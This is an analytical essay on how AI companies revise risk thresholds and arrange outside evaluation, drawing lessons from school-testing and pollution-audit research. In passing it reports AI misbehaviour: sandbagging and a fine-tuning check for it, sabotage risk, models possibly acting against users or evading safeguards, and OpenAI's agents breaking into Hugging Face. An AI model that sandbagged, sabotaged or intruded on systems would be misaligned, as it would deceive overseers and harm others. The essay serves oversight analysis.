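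NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, looked for such changes using NAEP, the same national test that researchers used to audit state scores, as a common scale. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) converted each state's pass mark to an equivalent NAEP score. Suppose 70% of a state's fourth-graders pass its reading test, and 70% of all its fourth-graders score above 205 on NAEP. The state's pass mark is then equivalent to about 205 on NAEP. If 80% pass two years later, and 80% score above 197 on NAEP, the pass mark has fallen by about 8 NAEP points.

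| Years | Lowered | Raised | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | At least 26 | 12 | Changes in one state's standard for one grade and subject |
| 2007–2009 | 2 | 8 | States that changed the pass mark on one or more exams |

The two rows count different things. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Buckley, 2011) describes the studies as covering reading and maths in grades 4 and 8, so one state could account for up to four of the 26 changes, and as few as seven states could have made them all. *NCES Finds States Lowered 'Proficiency' Bar* (Viadero, 2009), a news report, got this wrong at first and now carries a correction withdrawing the claim that most states had lowered their standards. Among states that changed their testing systems, the tests became less rigorous nearly half the time.

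The later figures, from Education Week (2011), show the opposite trend, even though the 2014 deadline was closer. State standards were still far below the national exam's. The incentive to lower a pass mark therefore doesn't prove that a state lowered it, and a reviewer has to measure each change.

A state could also leave its pass mark alone and still report misleading progress, so checking the threshold doesn't replace checking the score. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, 2011) compared changes in states' own results with changes on NAEP. In eighth-grade reading, the two differed in 14 of 18 states, and the state's own results looked better in 12 of those.

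AI developers have no shared test like NAEP for comparing their thresholds. But a reviewer can still apply a threshold's old and new definitions to the same model and see whether they disagree about whether the model meets it.

### Anthropic's two research thresholds in 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in March 2025 it split that threshold in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May, kept both. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

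At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard and write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against theft by states. The company described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

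As with biological weapons, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as passed unless it could show otherwise. It could rule out both research thresholds by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) logs every revision since 2023. In October 2024, the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, and dropped a fixed safety margin between tested models and thresholds. It said that frequent testing had crowded out better testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. It also weakened its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided, so that reaching it would prompt more tests but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

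Another revision narrowed the safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards. That may be right, but a reviewer should look closely at any standard that becomes easier to meet just as it starts to apply.

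### When the tests stopped ruling anything out

The software tasks could show that models were below the research thresholds only while the models failed the tasks. A model that completes most eight-hour tasks might be able to replace a junior researcher, or it might lack the judgement to choose a research question, and the tasks can't show which.

Anthropic had reached this point by early 2026. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but wrote in its policy log that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

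*wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a system card in which Anthropic said that all its AI research tests were close to saturation, meaning that models got nearly everything right. In the same card, staff who used the model heavily gave subjective estimates of how much it had sped up their work. The median was a factor of 2, and the mean was above 3. wunan doubted these figures because METR had previously found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

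By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which removed AI R&D-4. The new research threshold concerned systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working definition was the point at which a model could produce two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

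Under the 2025 policy, a model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the pace of progress would have required ASL-3 security and a written safety case. The same model would not reach the new research threshold in version 3.0. Version 3.0 does keep part of the old requirement, because it separately covers models with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic promised to report on those models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring.

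The bigger change was in what Anthropic promised to do. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 introduced the current policy's two columns, one for Anthropic's own plans and one for its recommendations for the industry, and committed Anthropic only to its own plans. Security strong enough to stop leading states had been required at AI R&D-5 but became a recommendation, while Anthropic's own plan promised ambitious research projects on how to achieve it.

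The remaining promises to delay depend on other companies. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay as needed to contain the risk if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and can't make that case.

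### The April and July definitions

Anthropic redefined the research threshold twice more within five months.

| Version | What reaches the threshold | How Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (2.2) | A model that can replace a junior researcher (AI R&D-4) or dramatically accelerate scaling (AI R&D-5) | It treats the threshold as passed unless it can show otherwise |
| February 2026 (3.0) | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | It makes a determination, with no named tests |
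| April 2026 (3.1) | Models that can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or a doubled pace of progress compared with the pace expected without AI's help | It determines that it observes or expects this, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| July 2026 (3.4) | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | As in April, but further acceleration must seem likely and not merely possible |

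The April change clarified the February wording, which some readers had found ambiguous because it could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the pace of progress. For example, if training compute normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on other things.

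Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to reach. But it also added a second way for a model to reach the threshold, by replacing all research staff, and let an expected doubling count as well as an observed one. Anthropic called the update minor on its policy page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's log. A reviewer should compare the definitions rather than rely on a company's description of how much they changed.

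The July change matters most when progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose models' scores on some index used to rise by at most 10 points a year without help from AI. New ideas have since become harder to find, so the scores would now rise by only 7 points a year without AI, but with it they rise by 15. That meets the April definition because it is 2.1 times the pace expected without AI, but it doesn't meet the July definition because it is only 1.5 times the fastest earlier pace.

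Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI produces better AI at an increasing pace. If AI merely offsets a slowdown, the pace may stay steady, and the other dangers won't arrive sooner than people expect. That is a coherent reason for the change. But the AI in the example is already doing much of the work, and if the slowdown ended, progress could speed up with little of the warning that the April definition would have given.

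### METR's reviews

Anthropic's February risk report concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

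METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR wrote a second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and reached the same verdict on the revised case.

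The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the latest definition took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

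The public version of the August report had sounded more certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with what METR disclosed about the private version. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

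No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In a separate study of Anthropic's pace, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

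With so much uncertainty, whether an estimate of 1.97 counts as crossing a threshold of 2 depends on who has the burden of proof. The 2025 rule would have required Anthropic to act as though it had crossed that threshold and apply safeguards, because it couldn't show that it was safely below. Under the 2026 rule, the threshold counts as met only once Anthropic determines that it is, so Anthropic could report in August that it had not reached a factor of 2.

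METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met the July definition. It concerns well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI's capabilities as a whole. AI may also have been helping with research during METR's comparison period, in which case the pace would be more than double that of a period without AI's help. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence.

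### The determination of 10 November and what followed

Zinner reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that, based on its forecasts and overall rate of progress, it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the decision, but the dates can't establish this, because Anthropic had seen the findings before publication and had its own data.

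Anthropic had already begun several of the measures it planned for this threshold. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, nearly three months before the target date. The determination can't have caused either step.

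The November determination may make outside review compulsory. Under version 3.4 of the policy, at least one outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. But Anthropic based the determination on a forecast, not on any current model, so it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply until it decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will show how Anthropic interprets the rule. Anthropic may choose an outside review anyway, since METR has already reviewed two reports when the policy didn't require it.

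The most visible change came on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, calls Anthropic's steps "voluntary actions" in a heading. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold doesn't automatically pause releases, so the determination may have contributed to the decision but didn't compel it.

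Pausing general release also does little to reduce the danger this threshold is meant to address. AI speeds up AI research mainly through the models that a company's own researchers use, and they can start using those models long before customers get them. A reviewer would need to know whether Anthropic also slowed its training runs or limited how its staff use the models.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to do more if a model had reached AI R&D-5. It would have needed security against theft by states and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. A forecast about future models might not have triggered those duties, but it would have meant that Anthropic had little time to prepare for them.

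### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments because it feared that if it paused alone, careless developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that a fixed list of safeguards for future models was too rigid, because nobody knew in advance which ones would work.

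Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the February rewrite in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange that followed. Calvin objected that the new policy abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that its models were safe. He also complained that Anthropic had written a weaker document to satisfy regulators, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company's record should be judged as a whole, including expensive steps such as its strict biological safeguards and its support for California's Senate Bill 53.

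Those steps are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety. They don't resolve the complaint about the policy, because a commitment is meant to let outsiders predict what a company will do when acting safely would mean large losses. A company with a good record can still act differently in the future, and a flexible policy gives outsiders fewer specific promises to hold it to.

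The argument about competitors is stronger, but it explains only why a company might make its promise to pause conditional. A company can report that it has crossed the threshold without promising to pause, so the argument doesn't explain why the definition of the threshold should change or the burden of proof should move.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

Some revisions are improvements, because early thresholds contain mistakes that only become clear in use. A reviewer can judge a revision by when the company made it, whether it makes action more or less likely, who approved it, and whether the company still reports results under the old definition.

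| Revision | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Two weeks after Anthropic reported difficulty in ruling out AI R&D-4 | Action less likely: removed the lower threshold and turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations |
| April 2026 | Five weeks later, after questions from readers | Mixed: chose the harder reading of "doubling", but added expected progress and the replacement of staff |
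| July 2026 | A week before the date covered by a report whose private estimate was just under 2 | Action less likely: added a second comparison that the pace must also exceed |

The timing of a revision proves little on its own. Anthropic must have been working on the February rewrite for longer than two weeks, and a threshold's faults often become visible only when a model gets close to it. But a last-minute revision, unlike one made years in advance, can be an attempt to exempt a particular model, so late revisions that make action less likely need the most justification.

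The April revision was mostly a correction. It resolved an ambiguity, and parts of it made the threshold easier to reach. The February revision weakened what Anthropic promised to do, as Anthropic acknowledged when it explained why it would no longer commit unilaterally to the strongest safeguards. The July revision is harder to classify, because Anthropic had a sensible reason for raising the threshold but did so when its own estimate was close to it. Other revisions strengthened the policy. Later in April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report, although thezvi noted that the trust had not used this power for the August report.

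Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than letting the team that builds the models rewrite the rules, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its governance structure. Anthropic promises to try not to weaken the goals in its safety roadmap merely because it can't achieve them, but it makes no similar promise about its thresholds.

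Anthropic's policy page lists every version of its policy, with marked-up copies that show the changes. But version 3.4 doesn't require the company to say whether its current models would have crossed the 2025 thresholds. Without that information, readers can see that a definition changed but can't tell whether the change altered any decision.

Two of Anthropic's estimates would be enough to tell whether the July revision kept its models below the threshold: how fast AI would now be progressing without AI's help, and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The revision did so if the July models had doubled one of these rates but not the other. Federal statisticians could check states' pass marks in this way because they had NAEP results for every state. Outsiders can't yet do the same for Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according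 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

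## Examining who controls the tests and who is shut out by them

A company with accurate tests and fixed thresholds can still decide which models to test, which outsiders may test them, and what those outsiders may publish. A threshold also imposes losses on whoever falls on the wrong side of it, including people who had no say in setting it. Researchers have measured both effects in schools. In India, economists ran a trial in which factories stopped choosing and paying their own auditors.

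### Pupils whose scores did not count

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools by the share of pupils who passed the state tests. A school had to reach the required share overall, in each large ethnic group and among poor pupils, so its weakest group often determined its rating. Pupils the school exempted, for example because they were in special education, did not count toward the rating.

Suppose the required share is 80%, and 78 of the 100 pupils in a group would pass. If the school exempts three who would fail, 78 of the remaining 97 pass, which is 80.4%, and the school gets its rating even though no pupil has learned more.

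In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), Julie Cullen and Randall Reback looked for this behaviour. They worked out from the state's rules which schools could improve their rating by exempting a few more pupils in a particular group. They compared exemption rates in those groups with rates in other groups at the same school, and at schools with less to gain. Exemptions rose more where they would help the rating. Cullen and Reback called the gaming moderate, but when the cut-off is fixed, a school's rating can depend on two or three pupils.

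*Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), by David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler, reports something similar in Florida. They followed individual pupils in six large counties before and after the state began to grade schools by test results. Once grading began, schools were more likely to reclassify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, which took them out of the results. Because the study followed the same pupils over time, a change in who attended the schools is unlikely to explain this. Some of the children probably had disabilities that their schools had overlooked, and may have got useful help. But the reclassification was concentrated in poor schools close to a failing grade, which suggests that the grade was often the reason.

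A reviewer who looked only at the scores in either state would have missed this, because the evidence is in the list of pupils without scores.

### Pupils near the pass mark

A school can also neglect pupils who do take the test. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied Chicago, where the No Child Left Behind Act attached consequences to an existing state test in 2002. Fifth-graders had taken the same test a year earlier, when the results had few consequences. Neal and Schanzenbach had third-grade scores for both groups, so they could compare children who had started at the same level.

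Once the test counted, pupils in the middle of the range did better by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, but the weakest pupils, about the bottom fifth, did not improve. An earlier reform in the same city produced much the same pattern, and where the pass mark differed, the gains tended to move with it. Schools got credit only for pupils who crossed the mark, so a teacher had little to gain from helping a child far below it.

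AI companies have a similar reason to concentrate on dangers whose test scores are close to a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 61% on a biology test and 85% on a cybersecurity test, and both have a cut-off of 60%. A little work to remove biological knowledge could bring the model below the biology cut-off, so the company would no longer have to apply a set of safeguards. Lowering the cybersecurity score to 75% would not change the rating, although it might prevent more harm. A reviewer should therefore ask how much the company spent on reducing dangers for which no likely test result would have changed its obligations.

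### Pupils who narrowly failed

Evidence about the other kind of gatekeeping comes from Massachusetts, where for years pupils had to pass an exam to graduate from high school. *The Consequences of High School Exit Examinations for Low-Performing Urban Students* (John Papay, Richard Murnane and John Willett, 2010) compared pupils who had narrowly failed the tenth-grade maths exam with pupils who had narrowly passed. A point or two either way is mostly luck, so the two groups had practically the same ability, and any later difference between them was probably due to failing.

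Among poor pupils in cities, narrowly failing the exam reduced the chance of graduating on time by 8 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on suburban pupils or better-off pupils in cities. Of those who failed, 89% took the exam again. Poor city pupils were as likely to retake it as suburban pupils with similar scores, but much less likely to pass the second time.

The design measures only how failing affects pupils near the pass mark, so it can't show whether having an exam made everybody else work harder. But it does show that the same pass mark can set people without resources back for a long time while only inconveniencing those who have them.

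### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many of its industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

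- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that about 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

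Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference didn't come from finding more scrupulous people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial can't show which of the changes produced the results, because the same plants got all of them. It also took place in a state whose regulator could shut down plants and reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. That probably explains why the worst polluters responded most. Honest reports might have achieved much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

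### Models that outsiders never test

A model that no outsider tests is the AI equivalent of an exempted pupil. Companies use their newest models internally first, sometimes for months, so a test tied to public release comes too late to affect that use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover internal use as well as public products, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

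Some companies have begun to include internal models in risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2 alongside the company's public models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The pilot was not tied to any release. Outsiders can therefore test internal models without slowing a launch, but so far they have done so only with companies that agreed to take part.

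Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the lightest level of outside access may be enough for a small update to an existing model. This is a sensible way to save effort, provided somebody tracks the total change across updates. If a model scores 40% on a test and each of five updates adds 4 points, it will reach 60% without any single update looking important. Comparing each version with the last one that outsiders tested in depth, rather than with the version just before it, would catch this.

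A reviewer can ask the company for a list of every model its staff or customers use, with the date it came into use, the date of its last outside test, and the reason for any gap. If most of the untested models are also its most capable ones, the average result of the published tests is a poor measure of the company's overall risk.

### How much evaluators can see, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to different words. White-box access is complete, so evaluators can examine the model's internal activity and train it further.

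The kind of access an evaluator has determines which errors they can find. One of the better checks for sandbagging is to train the model briefly on correct answers, which an evaluator with black-box access can't do. An evaluator with no access before release has to test the public product, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do.

Time matters as much. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can't write new ones, rerun those that went wrong, or do anything like the eight-week laboratory trial that gave the best evidence on biology. A company that allows only a week has in effect ruled out the strongest tests.

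Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around the safeguards, and overseeing them takes staff time. Attackers have already targeted one evaluator, METR, which disclosed that they stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of who opened what.

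### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The update also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the METR team has six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

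In November, OpenAI announced its pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

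Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read them. But if the internal model were the most worrying of the group, the public would hear only about the others.

Apollo has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. It also negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work, and has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the restrictions may leave Apollo unable to say whether OpenAI's models would act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it.

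In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could easily deter an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

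### What METR could publish in October and November

METR reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August risk report in two rounds, about two weeks apart, and disclosed the terms of each. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the new kind of access. The November work on automated research had broader terms, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises its staffing and interviews.

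| | October review | November assessment and review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report, internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's power to stop publication | Yes | None disclosed |
| Anthropic's power to redact | Any part of the review | Any information that wasn't already public |
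| What METR could disclose about redactions | That there were none | That there were some, and whether its findings depended on them |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the November one, yet it used none of that power in October and removed a great deal in November. The most likely reason is that METR had seen far more in November, so there was more to remove. A reviewer who counted redactions would rank the October review as more open, even though it was based on a document that Anthropic had written.

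A veto also does harm that readers can't see. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, two of them critical, and concludes that outsiders are mostly satisfied. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a review. But Jurkovic and colleagues could publish only because Anthropic allowed it, and readers can't know whether a harsher review would have appeared. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, which removes the problem for that work.

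The right to disclose redactions is very valuable. Because METR had it, readers of the November assessment know that the published evidence is the weaker part of the case. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real safety concern, since faster rivals would make the danger worse, but a company would also want to hide such information for commercial reasons. An outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

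Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this before the assessment came out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate. Most importantly for a reviewer, people could judge the evaluators, because when only a conclusion is published, a careless investigation looks the same as a good one and a company can get away with inviting a friendly evaluator.

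The November assessment partly fails this test because, as METR acknowledged, much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed. One remedy is to let someone else with authority see the full report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and in some cases to regulators, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena this one.

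### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, apart from free use of its models. It doesn't need the money, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its position is much better than that of the old auditors in Gujarat in how it is paid, but not in how it is chosen.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
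|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Chance | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing and workspace |
| What could happen after an unwelcome report | The plant could hire somebody else | The next assignment was still random | Anthropic could end the access | OpenAI could refuse further access |

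Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The article also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

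The objection about revocable access is the most serious, because access matters more to METR than a fee would. An evaluator that loses access has nothing to report on. But Gyges was writing in September, and in November METR published the unwelcome view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of its thresholds. This is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic at least once. Anthropic's response to METR's next request for access will be better evidence of whether an evaluator can contradict a company without losing access.

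Such ties are hard to avoid while so few people understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the company. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from a larger auditing industry, but the proposals would restrict those organisations too.

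None of the published arrangements includes the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform, a second team that repeats a random sample of the first team's measurements. In Gujarat, those repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59% when auditors had reported 7%.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding.

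The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are no penalties for missing the deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

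Companies will hire auditors before they settle the standards for their controls. This order is awkward because the first contracts may fix what an auditor examines before anyone has agreed what a company should be doing.

Hiring an auditor also leaves most of the audit's terms open. A company could meet the deadline with a contract that gives the auditor a week, excludes internal models and lets the company veto the report. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitment under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but points out that the pilot falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. If both are true, the accord requires less than the companies had already offered.

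Each company still chooses its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The accord also gives no one a power like the Gujarat regulator's to act on a bad report, though other laws might. In January, a reviewer will therefore learn the most from the contract terms and much less from the list of names. The most important term is whether auditors may say publicly what they were not allowed to see.

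### Who bears the cost of testing

Thorough testing is a fixed cost, which falls hardest on small developers. If a full set of evaluations costs $3 million, a company with revenue of $15 billion spends 0.02% of it, and one with revenue of $30 million spends 10%. Evaluators like METR and Apollo are also scarce, and the largest companies are using up their time. METR's November assessment took about half a year of one person's work, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take two years' worth.

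Safeguards widen the gap between large and small developers. When a large company's model narrowly crosses a cut-off, the company can apply filters and security it has already built. A small developer whose model gets the same score may have to abandon the release. Similarly, all the pupils in Massachusetts could retake the exam, but the poorer ones were less likely to pass it.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't rely on most of the safeguards that other companies use, such as monitoring users, blocking dangerous requests and closing accounts. Those safeguards work only while the model stays on the company's own computers. People who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals. A developer whose model reaches a capability threshold can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, or it can keep the weights private. Keeping them private also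 hurts academics, many of whom study open models because no company will give them deep access to a closed one.

Defenders lose out when a company restricts access, as OpenAI did when it limited who could use Astra to confirm software flaws. A hospital's only security engineer may need that help as much as a large security firm does, but is less likely to have applied for approval.

### When those costs are worth accepting

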